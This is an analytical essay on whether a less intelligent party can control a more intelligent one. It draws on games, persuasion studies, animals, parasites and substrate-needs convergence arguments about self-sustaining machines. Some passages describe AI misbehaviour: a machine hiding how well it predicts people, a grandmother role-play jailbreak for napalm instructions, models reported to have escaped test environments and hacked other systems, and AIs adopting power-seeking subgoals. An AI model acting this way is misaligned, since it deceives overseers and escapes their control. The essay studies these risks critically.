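The paradox arises only if David knows about Clara's foresight. If he thought she was guessing, he might swerve to be safe, and she would go straight and get 4. She would also get 4 if she could commit to going straight before he decided, but her foresight would then play no part. An intelligent machine in Clara's position would therefore have reason to hide how well it predicted people, or to commit first. It might commit more convincingly than a person could, if others could read its code and see that it would not give way.

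People can sometimes put themselves in David's position. If a law cut the power to any system that refused an inspection, and no official could grant an exception, a system that foresaw this and preferred inspection to losing power would submit. Repeated games offer other possibilities, such as zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a relation between both players' scores. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, though it might still hold for most dealings between people and a machine that has studied them, depending on how people behave.

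### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a model of people's choices can be used to steer those choices. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict players' next choices fairly well. A second program, the adversary, then played against this network many times and learned which moves made it behave as the researchers wanted. Finally, the adversary played against new people while the network kept track of each person's choices.

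In one game, people repeatedly chose the left or right of two squares and earned a cent whenever their square held a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It placed the rewards before each choice, but had to give each square exactly 25 over the whole game. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% one might expect when both squares hold equal numbers of rewards.

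Simulated games showed how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target square heavily at first. Once a player had settled on that square, it placed rewards on the other one, where she was unlikely to find them. If she switched squares, it briefly increased the target's rewards to bring her back. Some players would try the other square, find nothing and return to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

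These tactics depended on having a model of the right kind of player. Against simulated human players, the adversary got 76% of choices onto the target square. Another adversary, trained the same way but on a standard learning algorithm instead of on people, got only 58% against the same simulated players.

The other two games gave the adversary different powers. In one, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, and it got no information about how the player was doing. It still raised the average number of errors over 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7.

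In the last game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible paid back generously in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last. It earned more than a partner that paid back at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to leave both sides with equal totals, and it produced a smaller gap between the totals than either of the other two.

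By the four tests, the adversary had strong influence over the players but not control. The researchers could choose its target, but only between two squares or between profit and fairness. The adversary did not hold players to the target very firmly, since they chose the other square 30% of the time. It also faced no deliberate opposition. A player who wanted to resist could have tossed a coin. She would then have chosen each square half the time and earned 25 rewards on average, wherever the adversary put them. The researchers did not try to change the target in the middle of a game.

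The adversary was also far less intelligent than the players. The network that predicted their choices had at most ten memory cells, and neither program could do anything except play its game. This counts against premise 2, since the less intelligent party had the predictive advantage, at least in that game. The result gives premise 3 some support, but the adversary also decided where the rewards went, which no player could do. If the players had placed the rewards and the adversary had made the choices, its model of them would have been much less useful.

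### AI systems against expert persuaders

A preference for one of two squares is easy to change because it hardly matters to anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could change political opinions and raise real money. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

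The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

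The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from speed rather than foresight, so this result is weaker support for premise 3 than it looks. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The systems also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Prediction may have played some part, because a persuader has to guess which claims will impress the listener, but the debaters could make such guesses too.

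The AI systems' persuasion was also influence rather than control, though over something people care about more. The systems argued for the proposals they were given, and nobody could choose how strongly a person would end up agreeing with one. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. About half of those who disagreed at the start still did not support the proposal afterwards, and the experiments did not test whether a rival persuader could win back the others. Nor did anyone try to persuade the same people of the opposite view, which would have tested whether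 the target could change.

Lasting control may still be possible despite this decay. A thermostat keeps a room warm by turning the heater back on when the room cools. A system that talked to the same person every week might similarly keep her opinion at a chosen position. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would have this effect. The investor hears from her program every month, so this question matters more to her than the size of the effect after one conversation. It would also matter whether she heard from anyone who disagreed with the program.

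In both studies, people set the targets and the programs pursued them, even though the people could not have typed 300 words in a second and probably could not have worked out the adversary's tactics by hand. A system can therefore have an advantage over the people it deals with while someone else decides what that advantage is used for.

### Chaotic environments

Some environments limit how far anyone can steer, because small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. In the chaotic equation that Touchette and Lloyd simulated, errors grow by about half at every step. An initial error of one thousandth of the range of possible values therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about 17 steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 17 steps. In such an environment, a superintelligence with vastly better instruments could forecast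 further ahead than people, but perhaps not much further.

Supporters of a theory called substrate-needs convergence, which concerns AI systems that could maintain themselves without human help, think that even a superintelligence could not predict events well enough to control them. They compare such a system to Hari Seldon, the "psychohistorian" of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, rather than to a puppet-master whose factories and robots do exactly what it intends. Seldon forecasts the history of a galaxy and guides it with a few well-placed nudges, which works because in the novels the actions of countless people average out. They argue that in the real world the system's forecasts would go badly wrong in ways that no revision could fix. Small interventions would then fail to keep events on course, and larger ones would have even more unintended effects.

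If this is right, it should not reassure anyone, because a self-sustaining system could crowd people out without bringing the world to a state it had chosen, much as cane toads spread across northern Australia without controlling anything.

But Seldon has to see centuries ahead because he can intervene so rarely. A controller that frequently measures and corrects can manage with short forecasts. Touchette and Lloyd's controller kept their chaotic equation close to one value for a hundred steps, although nobody could have forecast it nearly that far ahead. Conant and Ashby call such control by error primitive, but describe how well it works as a backup. When cold air blows on a cow, her skin senses it and her body starts producing heat before her blood cools. If her blood cools anyway, a centre in her brain detects the drop and makes her body produce more heat.

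Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA engineers sent an old spacecraft to a comet with the little fuel it had left, by flying it past the Moon several times. They used the same mechanics that astronomers use to predict eclipses, but they could also change the spacecraft's path because it had thrusters.

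Frequent correction still fails if the first error is fatal or if disturbances arrive faster than the controller can respond. A system that had to keep a whole planet's industry running might well face both problems. That wouldn't necessarily let people resist it, because chaos shortens their forecasts too. In a conflict, a side can benefit from predicting further ahead than its opponent, even if it can't predict far. A chess player who can calculate five moves ahead will usually beat one who can calculate three, though neither can see the end of the game.

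## Animals, infants and parasites: what the cases show

If the less intelligent can control the more intelligent, there should be examples of it. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, asked his interviewer for one, but the interviewer had none. Hinton suggested Covid and then rejected it, because a virus makes no decisions and is "not in charge". The virus affects people enormously but does not control them. The only real example Hinton knew was a baby controlling its mother. He repeated this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he went on to propose that developers give AI systems maternal instincts.

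Cats, cuckoo chicks and some parasites also seem to get more intelligent animals to do what benefits them. By contrast, people have turned wolves into dogs but failed to get rid of rabbits.

### Babies and mothers

Hinton saw limits to his example. The mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", she cares about the baby's welfare, and the gap in intelligence between them is smaller than the one he expects between people and machines.

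A crying baby can usually get its mother out of bed at three in the morning however tired she is, so its influence on her withstands a good deal of disturbance. But it has only a few targets, such as being fed or picked up, and she has to guess which one it wants. Hinton also describes an older baby who drops his spoon from the highchair, watches his mother pick it up, looks at her and drops it again. Hinton thinks the baby is trying to get control of her. This looks more like control than crying does, since the baby chooses when to start and can do it again, but his mother can end the game by putting the spoon in a drawer.

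Mothers can also resist a baby's crying. In Times Higher Education's *Women and children first*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy recalls that educated women of her mother's generation thought responding to a crying baby would make it cry more. Hrdy says the opposite is true, but the belief still gave mothers a reason not to respond.

It is also unclear who is regulating whom. The mother wants to keep her baby fed, warm and safe, and the cry alerts her when something is wrong. Similarly, a dam operator gets out of bed when a gauge sounds an alarm, but nobody would say that the gauge controls her. *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal* mentions the theory that infants' cries and their carers' hearing evolved to fit each other, which makes sense if both benefit from the signal.

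Unlike a gauge, the young can gain by exaggerating their need. Parents and offspring are not genetically identical, so a chick may do best with more food than is best for its parents to give. *The evolution of begging* (Rodríguez-Gironés, Cotton and Kacelnik, 1996) describes models in which begging roughly reflects real need because begging harder has a drawback, such as using up energy. A starving chick gains enough from an extra meal to make the effort worthwhile, while a well-fed chick does not. On this account, the young influence their parents largely because the parents benefit from responding.

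### Cats and cuckoos

Some animals get strangers to respond as a parent would. In *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009) played 50 people recordings of 10 cats purring, some while seeking food and some in other situations, all at equal volume. Even listeners who had never owned a cat judged the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant. These purrs contained an extra, higher sound, which Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015) puts at 220 to 520 hertz, similar to a human baby's cry. When McComb and her colleagues removed only that sound, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

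The experiment measured what people thought of a sound and did not test whether they would feed a cat in response. The evidence that owners do comes mostly from owners themselves, including McComb, whose cat Pepo regularly woke her by purring. She told HealthDay (2009) that cats learn to exaggerate the cry because it works, and that they have years to train their owners. Not all cats do it. According to the University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation*, the habit seems to develop mostly in cats that live alone with one person, since purring goes unnoticed in a busy household.

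A cat that learns by trial and error which sound gets it breakfast has influence over its owner, and it can switch from asking for food to asking for attention. But it does badly on the test of opposition. McComb thinks the purr works better than open meowing partly because meowing is likely to get the cat thrown out. The owner also decides what the cat eats, whether it sees a vet and usually whether it has kittens.

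The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its chick pushes out the hosts' eggs or young, and the hosts then feed only the cuckoo. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, found how the chick gets enough food from reed warblers, which are much smaller than a grown cuckoo. Warbler parents judge their brood's hunger by its open mouths and its calls. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, which would bring it too little food by sight alone. It makes up for this with exaggerated calls, and the warblers give it as much care as they would give a whole brood of their own. In related experiments, warblers brought more food to their own young when they heard recordings of one cuckoo chick or a warbler brood, but not when they heard a single warbler chick.

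The cuckoo's success depends on its hosts' existing rule for feeding. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that exaggerated calls reduced parental care in an uncommon host. Some cuckoos can adjust their calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze cuckoo, whose chicks normally sound like young fairy-wrens. When researchers moved newly hatched chicks to thornbill nests, the chicks still sought food but gradually changed their calls until they sounded like young thornbills.

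Hosts can also resist a cuckoo. Fairy-wrens abandon some nests that contain only a cuckoo chick, and many species throw out eggs that look wrong. A chick that gets past these defences strongly influences how hard its hosts work until it leaves, but it can only make them feed and protect it.

### Parasites that steer their hosts

Some parasites have more drastic effects, making an animal do things that kill it. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect ants in tropical forests. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf and dies with its jaws locked. A stalk then grows from its head and drops spores onto the forest floor, where other ants walk. In Thailand, Andersen and colleagues (2009) found the dead ants about 25 centimetres above the ground, where the air was damp. When they moved the corpses up to the canopy or down to the floor, the fungus did much worse.

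The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which can reproduce sexually only in cats, steers its hosts less precisely. Healthy rats avoid the smell of cats. Berdoy and colleagues (2000) put rats in pens with a different smell in each corner and found that infected rats avoided the cat-scented corner less, and some even preferred it. Later experiments with mice suggest that the infection makes them bolder in general. Either change could lead cats to eat more infected rodents, though many infected rodents never meet a cat. The parasite also infects people, but this does little to help it reach a cat because cats rarely eat people.

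Neither parasite needs to foresee anything. Fungi varied in the chemicals they released into ants, and those whose ants died above a damp trail left more descendants than those whose ants died in the nest, where other ants remove the dead. Over a very long time, and through many failed infections, natural selection produced what an engineer might have designed with a model of the ant. The less intelligent party can therefore steer the more intelligent one without predicting it, which neither premise 2 nor premise 3 of the argument from prediction allows for.

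But all this selection produced a single outcome. The fungus can't make an ant carry seeds or attack another nest, and if the forest dries out, only another long round of selection can change where the ants go to die. If a fungus had desires, it might count as controlling the ant under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, which requires only that a controller reach the states it desires. By the four tests, it resembles a thermostat with a fixed setting. It brings the ant to one state and holds it there, whatever the ant would otherwise do, but it can't choose or change that state.

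### Breeding tame foxes

The biologist Michael Purugganan (2022) describes domestication as a relationship in which one species actively manages the survival and reproduction of another to get resources or services from it. People have domesticated dozens of species, and one experiment shows how much control domestication can give.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999), he began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. The team then graded the foxes and bred only from the friendliest, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the top grade, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. The share rose to 35%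 by the twentieth generation and to at least 70% after 30 to 35 generations. A separate line that the team bred for aggression towards people became more aggressive.

Belyaev's team passed all four tests. They chose the target and moved steadily towards it, and they could have changed direction by breeding from different foxes. The foxes could not resist, because they lived in cages and the team decided which of them would mate. The team only had to recognise a friendly fox and know that friendly foxes tend to have friendly pups. They did not need a detailed model of a fox's mind or genes.

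Breeding gives control over a lineage, which differs from control over an animal at a given moment. A breeder can make the next generation of foxes tamer, but she still needs gloves, a cage or training to deal with the fox that is trying to bite her now. A lion tamer may control one lion for ten minutes without having any say in what its cubs will be like. Breeding is also slow, because the breeder can correct a mistake only when the next litter arrives.

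Breeders don't control traits they don't select for. Foxes bred for tameness turned out to be unusually good at following human gestures, though nobody had bred them for that. Unselected traits can also be harmful. In the early nineteenth century, Irish farmers widely grew a potato called the Lumper because it yielded well on poor soil. It was also very susceptible to blight, and its failure brought on the famine of 1845 to 1852.

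### Emus and rabbits

In November 1932, wheat farmers in Western Australia got the army to help against some 20,000 emus that were damaging their crops. Major G. P. W. Meredith arrived with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The soldiers predicted the birds' movements well enough to ambush about a thousand near a dam, but their gun jammed after they had killed a dozen or so, and the other birds scattered. When the army withdrew in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds.

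The Emu War, which people tell as a joke about humans losing to birds, is weak evidence about intelligence. The soldiers knew where the emus would be but had little means of stopping them. The government then paid farmers to kill emus instead, awarding more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934, and fences later kept many of the birds off the wheat.

Rabbits make a better case, because Australians have fought them for more than a century with much better science. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released about two dozen rabbits in Victoria in 1859 for hunting, and they spread across most of the continent. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long to keep them out, but some had passed the line before workers finished it.

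In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. By common estimates, the population fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years. But mosquitoes carried the virus between rabbits and had little time to pick it up from a rabbit that died quickly, so milder strains spread further. The surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance. Frank Fenner and his colleagues repeatedly tested rabbits from one district against a strain that had once killed about 90% of them. After seven epidemics, that strain killed only about a quarter. Researchers then turned to a second virus, which escaped from an island test site in 1995 before anyone had decided to release it.

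The rabbits and the virus evolved in response to what people had done, so people faced something like an opponent, although neither was planning against them. Even scientists who understood exactly what was happening could not keep the virus as deadly as it had been. People had a very strong influence on the number of rabbits but could not hold it where they wanted it. Australians have had similar trouble with cane toads.

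People can control rabbits in some conditions, and neither case shows otherwise. By 2014, a campaign with poison bait and hunting dogs had removed every rabbit from Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica. The island is small, and new rabbits could not reach it on their own.

### Wolves among monkeys, and bees among people

Unequal species can also live together without either controlling the other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander through herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone, although they would be easy prey. In one study, the wolves caught rodents in about two-thirds of their attempts among the monkeys, compared with a quarter elsewhere. The monkeys may get some protection from other predators in return. When one wolf seized a young gelada, the adults forced it to drop the infant and drove the wolf away. The monkeys can therefore enforce the arrangement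 to some extent, but the two species are also fairly evenly matched.

People keep bees alive and protect them from disease because many crops need pollination and a substitute would be expensive. Some writers conclude that a weaker party can be safe as long as it remains useful. They add that war between species is unusual, since people mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton.

The example of bees is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the stronger species always destroys the weaker. But it concerns safety rather than control. Bees affect people without controlling them, and they didn't set out to make themselves indispensable. A beekeeper can move the hive, replace the queen or burn a diseased colony, and the bees can do little except sting. Species that people ignore are no safer, since many rainforest species have died out because people who had nothing against them wanted the land.

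### What the ants could ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what a weaker party would do with control over a stronger one, leaving aside whether it could get that control. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them by doing what ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. He tells seven short stories, written as memoirs by these humans.

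In four of the stories, the humans stay close to what ants can understand. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they can't save the ants from disease. In one story they have never studied disease. In the other three they understand it, but their actions are restricted. In the first of these, they may not act on theories that ants can't grasp. In the second, they may only give information. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

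Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. If they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, they start farming anteaters and releasing them next to the colonies to spear them. If they must protect the ants but may never alter an ant hill, they fill other planets with laboratories while the ants stay on Earth. In the last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

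He finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. His stories also illustrate that a controller can choose only among targets it can conceive of, a difficulty the four tests can miss. An ant might pass every test on targets involving bridges and anteaters and still lose its colony to a fungus it can't conceive of.

The stories in which the colonies die are a little less bleak than they seem, because without human help the fungus would have killed the ants anyway, and anteaters would have eaten more of them first. Conitzer grants that some of his scenarios might be acceptable if people are honest about their limits. It also matters whether the weaker party fails to understand the means or the end. A patient who has never heard of bacteria can still tell her doctor that she wants to live and judge whether the treatment worked, while Conitzer's ants can't ask for their colony to survive.

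He accepts that the comparison fails in several ways, including that real ants could never have brought any of this about. He suspects that many researchers imagine a smaller gap, where the less intelligent party could still understand what matters with enough effort and help. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

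### What the cases support

The table applies the four tests to the main cases. When a party has no desires, as with the fungus, "influence" means only that the effect helps the party reproduce.

| Case | Chooses the target? | Holds it against disturbance? | Holds it against opposition? | Can change it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and mother | Among a few | Mostly | No | Among a few | Strong influence |
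| Cat and owner | Among a few | Partly | No | Among a few | Influence |
| Cuckoo chick and hosts | No | Mostly | Partly | No | Strong influence |
| *Ophiocordyceps* and ant | No | Mostly | Mostly | No | Strong influence |
| *Toxoplasma* and rat | No | Partly | Partly | No | Influence |
| Breeders and a line of foxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over generations | Control |
| Australians and mainland rabbits | Yes | Partly | No | In principle | Strong influence |
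| Bees and people | No | No | No | No | Effect |

The rabbit case shows that intelligence isn't enough for control, and the fungus case shows that a party can have strong influence without any intelligence. But intelligence might still help a great deal, since the only party that passes all four tests is a group of people dealing with foxes, which are less intelligent than they are. Even so, these people owed their success as much to cages and to deciding which foxes could breed as to anything they knew about foxes.

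None of the less intelligent parties in these cases has control, so Hinton's baby is at most an example of strong influence. Each also depends on something in the other party that the less intelligent party did not plan, such as a mother's care or a warbler's rule for feeding. The cuckoo's hosts lose their own brood, so this dependence doesn't require shared interests.

These cases can't show how often the more intelligent party wins, because people picked them for being striking. They are also a poor guide to whether a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one. A fungus fails two of the tests because it has no plans, and it would fail them however stupid its host was. A test of whether greater intelligence prevents control would need a less intelligent party that could form a goal for the more intelligent one, pursue it deliberately and later change its mind, which a cuckoo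 chick can't do.

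## Whether the animal and ecological analogies carry over to artificial systems

Chocolate can kill dogs because they are slow to break down theobromine, one of its ingredients. It is dangerous to cats for the same reason. A plush dog looks far more like a dog than a cat does, but chocolate can't poison it. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse explained that an argument from analogy is good if the two cases share the features that produce the result. Other similarities and differences matter little. Hesse also allowed for features that nobody has compared yet, which include much about future AI.

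A natural case such as the baby or the cane toad is a guide to AI only if AI shares the feature that produced the result. The fact that machines aren't alive is therefore not enough to dismiss these cases.

### What produced the results in nature

Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick because they inherited a rule for feeding their own young. AI systems did not inherit parental instincts, but language models are trained on human writing, which is full of people responding to each other's pleas, and they learn some of these responses. In 2023, users got a chatbot to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to describe the process at bedtime. They exploited a learned habit much as the cuckoo exploits an inherited one. However, a company can train such a habit away, so it may not last.

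A shared history also helps people understand animals. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, points out that we know why a bird flies off when we approach, because we run from danger too. He expects advanced AI agents to be much harder to understand, since they may have different senses, needs and vulnerabilities.

Bees are safe with beekeepers partly because crops need pollination. AI systems currently depend on people far more than people depend on bees. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, a 2023 podcast, Landry says that making a single microchip takes resources and coordination from about six continents. He expects AI's dependence on people to end. Machines already do much physical work better than people, are starting to do intellectual work better, and never needed people in order to reproduce. He thinks the machine economy will separate from the human one as people have less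 and less to sell.

People and cows need much the same air, water and temperature, so when people keep their surroundings fit for themselves, they mostly keep them fit for cows too. Machines need different conditions. Landry notes that the chemistry of life works at around room temperature, while making machine parts takes temperatures from 500 to 1,500 degrees Celsius, and finished computers run best somewhere cold and dry. This difference doesn't have to cause conflict. For example, a potter can work next to a kiln at 1,200 degrees because the heat stays inside.

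Natural selection had a very long time to fit the *Ophiocordyceps* fungus to its ants, whereas a person who learned by trial and error how to steer an AI system might have to start again when the next version came out. But fast change also helps engineers, who can retrain a system and test it within weeks. Belyaev had to wait for a new litter to see whether his foxes were tamer.

Finally, an animal's body is limited in size, and most of the harm it does stays nearby. A wolf has only one set of jaws, so a group of geladas could drive it off. Minai expects AI agents to copy and improve their minds easily, and a fault in software that runs in a million places is in all of them. The cane toads, as a population, were not limited in size or confined to one place either, and they could live in Queensland without anyone's help. An AI system that could maintain and copy itself would therefore be more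 like them than like a baby.

### Toddlers and machine civilisations

A critic asked Ellen why people can toilet train a toddler but could not persuade a superintelligent machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen's answer concerns what he calls self-sufficient learning machinery, which could run, repair and replace all its parts without people.

A toddler depends on adults and descends from children who listened to them. Self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people, and obeying them would limit its growth, so Ellen expects selection to favour parts that don't obey. Using a toilet also protects the toddler from disease, whereas machines that left the Earth would lose their mines and factories. A toddler who seriously harms his family suffers too, but machines that poisoned the air would be harmed little. If people bombed them in return, Ellen thinks the bombing would hurt people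 more than the machines.

He adds that civilisation survives even though some toddlers refuse to learn and a few adults never do, but if most of the machines left for other planets, those that stayed could be enough to end it. Ellen compares asking all the machines to leave with expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. He also doubts that parents control toddlers very much.

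Ellen's objection is a good answer to the toddler comparison, because toilet training works only when children depend on adults and inherit a tendency to pay attention to them. The objection applies only partly to current systems, which lack that inherited tendency but do depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. It would apply fully only if people let that dependence end.

### How machines could crowd people out without intending to

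Ellen and Landry also argue that self-sufficient machinery would eventually kill everyone, even if no machine wanted to. This is the theory of substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material that a thing is made of. The argument has five steps:

1. Machine parts wear out, so machinery that keeps itself going must make new parts. It has to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
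2. The parts vary, because the machinery learns new code, changes its hardware and never copies hardware perfectly.
3. Every part has side effects on its surroundings. Some side effects make the machinery more likely to keep or copy the part, so parts with those effects become more common.
4. Machine parts need different conditions from people, so these side effects gradually make the world better for machines and worse for people.
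5. No control system can detect and correct all the side effects, so conditions eventually leave the range in which people can live.

Suppose two versions of a program run chemical plants. One version lets slightly more waste into the river, too little for the sensors to detect, and its plants stop less often for cleaning. Those plants produce more, so the machinery builds more of them and installs that version in each. Nobody has decided to poison the river, just as small dinosaurs, Ellen remarks, had no motive for turning the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers. The argument therefore differs from the more familiar worry that a clever planner will seek money and computing power whatever its goal.

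Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this process would take less than 500 years to wipe out life across whole ecosystems. Machine evolution would start from working code rather than from nothing, code spreads in seconds, and a factory can make hardware in days or months. These are good reasons to expect machine evolution to be much faster than biological evolution, but they don't support any particular number of years.

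Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, doubted that machines would need so much of the planet. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and its data centres into 1,000, and said that farming had done far more damage. Landry replied that pollution spreads beyond the factories. Farmland spread mainly to meet demand from people who lived elsewhere, and machines could create similar demand for mines and chemicals.

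Landry also argued that if energy use keeps growing as it has, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in under 400 years. That is too soon for any likely rate of growth. If energy use grew tenfold every century, the surface would be near the boiling point of water after 400 years and would take over 900 years to become as hot as the Sun's. The corrected figures still support Rutt's reply that exponential growth always stops somewhere. He proposed stopping it deliberately by limiting energy use to about 4,000 watts per person, roughly what people in Portugal use. Landry agreed that people should learn to make such choices together. Such a limit would work only if people could still make the machinery obey it.

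### Design, sacred cows and the burden of proof

Ellen's critic accepted that physical needs would put pressure on machines but saw no reason why this pressure must always outweigh other influences. Evolution gave toddlers a tendency to heed adults, and engineers might design an equivalent into machines, which is the aim of alignment research. People also keep the AI systems they like and drop the others, so AI is developing under a kind of selection in people's favour.

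Ellen thinks that selection would remove any such design once the machinery could rebuild itself. He compares a built-in safeguard to a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria. Parts without the safeguard would do better and replace the rest. But this assumes that nothing else removes the parts without it. If the other machines withheld spare parts from any machine that lacked the safeguard, losing it would be a disadvantage.

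The critic's best example of lasting restraint was the cow in India. Most Hindus could eat beef but have refrained for a very long time. Someone else in the debate gave an economic reason: a landless family can still keep a cow by grazing it on other people's land. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution. Cows and people also have similar needs, cows give milk, and some Indians do slaughter or export cattle. Besides, a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size, while machines could turn whatever they took into more machines, so nearly all of them would have to hold back permanently.

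Ellen's point about time weakens his own argument, since 4,000 years is eight times as long as Landry gives the machines to destroy the biosphere. His point about growth is much stronger, because a few people who break the rule against eating cows don't multiply until no cows are left. The example still shows that millions of independent agents can go without something useful for centuries without anyone forcing them all to. It doesn't show that cows control people, or that machines would have anything like a religion to restrain them.

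The critic also objected to calling safe AI impossible. Whether a mind can manage its own evolution depends on the mind and its world, and in a simple enough world it surely could. Engineers can also add many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replied that such safeguards work in aircraft because engineers know what they have to protect, while machinery that keeps learning and rebuilding itself would outgrow them. He added that even if safety were impossible only in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is true, but practical impossibility is a weaker claim than the one he set out to defend, and people would have to weigh it against evidence about particular systems.

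In August 2025 Ellen, posting under his first name, published a list of errors that he thought his critics made. Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, has four of them:

- They treat evolution as a program running on a computer. In fact it works through every physical effect that the machine parts have, while a control program works only with the signals it computes.
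- They reduce evolution to random mutations that parents pass to offspring, or to competition between selfish agents.
- They expect machine evolution to be slow because biological evolution was.
- They use "control" to mean setting a machine's goals, and forget the sensors and actuators that any engineer would ask about.

The third and fourth complaints are fair. The first matters most, because Remmelt concludes from it that control cannot "beat" evolution everywhere, however stupid evolution is. But control has to correct only the effects that threaten what people need, just as the ferryman doesn't have to respond to every eddy. People can be slow to recognise these effects, though, as when they put lead in petrol for decades.

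Evolution also needs variation. Exact copying lets code spread fast, but it leaves no differences for selection to act on. Code would hardly evolve at all if every machine regularly checked its copy against a master, but it might evolve very quickly if each machine passed on whatever it had learned. The designers partly control which of these happens, at least at first.

Animal bodies show that control can hold back selection for a time. Cells copy themselves, vary and compete, which favours cells that divide without limit. Yet bodies suppress most cancers for decades while detecting only a little of what their cells do. These defences evolved because animals without them died young. A machine population would need a similar way to remove its failures, and would need it for much longer than one lifetime.

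### No inherited ambition, and a designer

Some differences between AI and animals are reassuring. Many animals fight for territory or rank because doing so helped their ancestors have more offspring. AI systems have no such ancestors, so they have no drive to dominate unless training produces one.

Minai disagrees in part. He thinks any generally intelligent agent needs drives, above all self-preservation, because without them it could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world. This is true of a wild animal, which nobody will repair, but less clearly true of a program whose owners keep backups and restart it when it crashes.

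However, a system might seek power without any such drive. Rogelberg reports that Hinton expects clever AI agents to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control very quickly, because both help with almost any task. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* reports that he repeated the point in 2026, saying that a system much smarter than people would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". In his example, a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to get rid of people, while a more intelligent one might realise that the instruction was meant to help them.

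Recent incidents fit this account better than they fit inherited ambition. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. In *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), the computer scientist Ben Goertzel called the models amoral rather than evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals. A subgoal like this is easier to remove than a drive. If a system can finish its task most easily by asking permission, it has no reason to seize control, whereas a stallion will fight for rank even when he has all the hay he wants.

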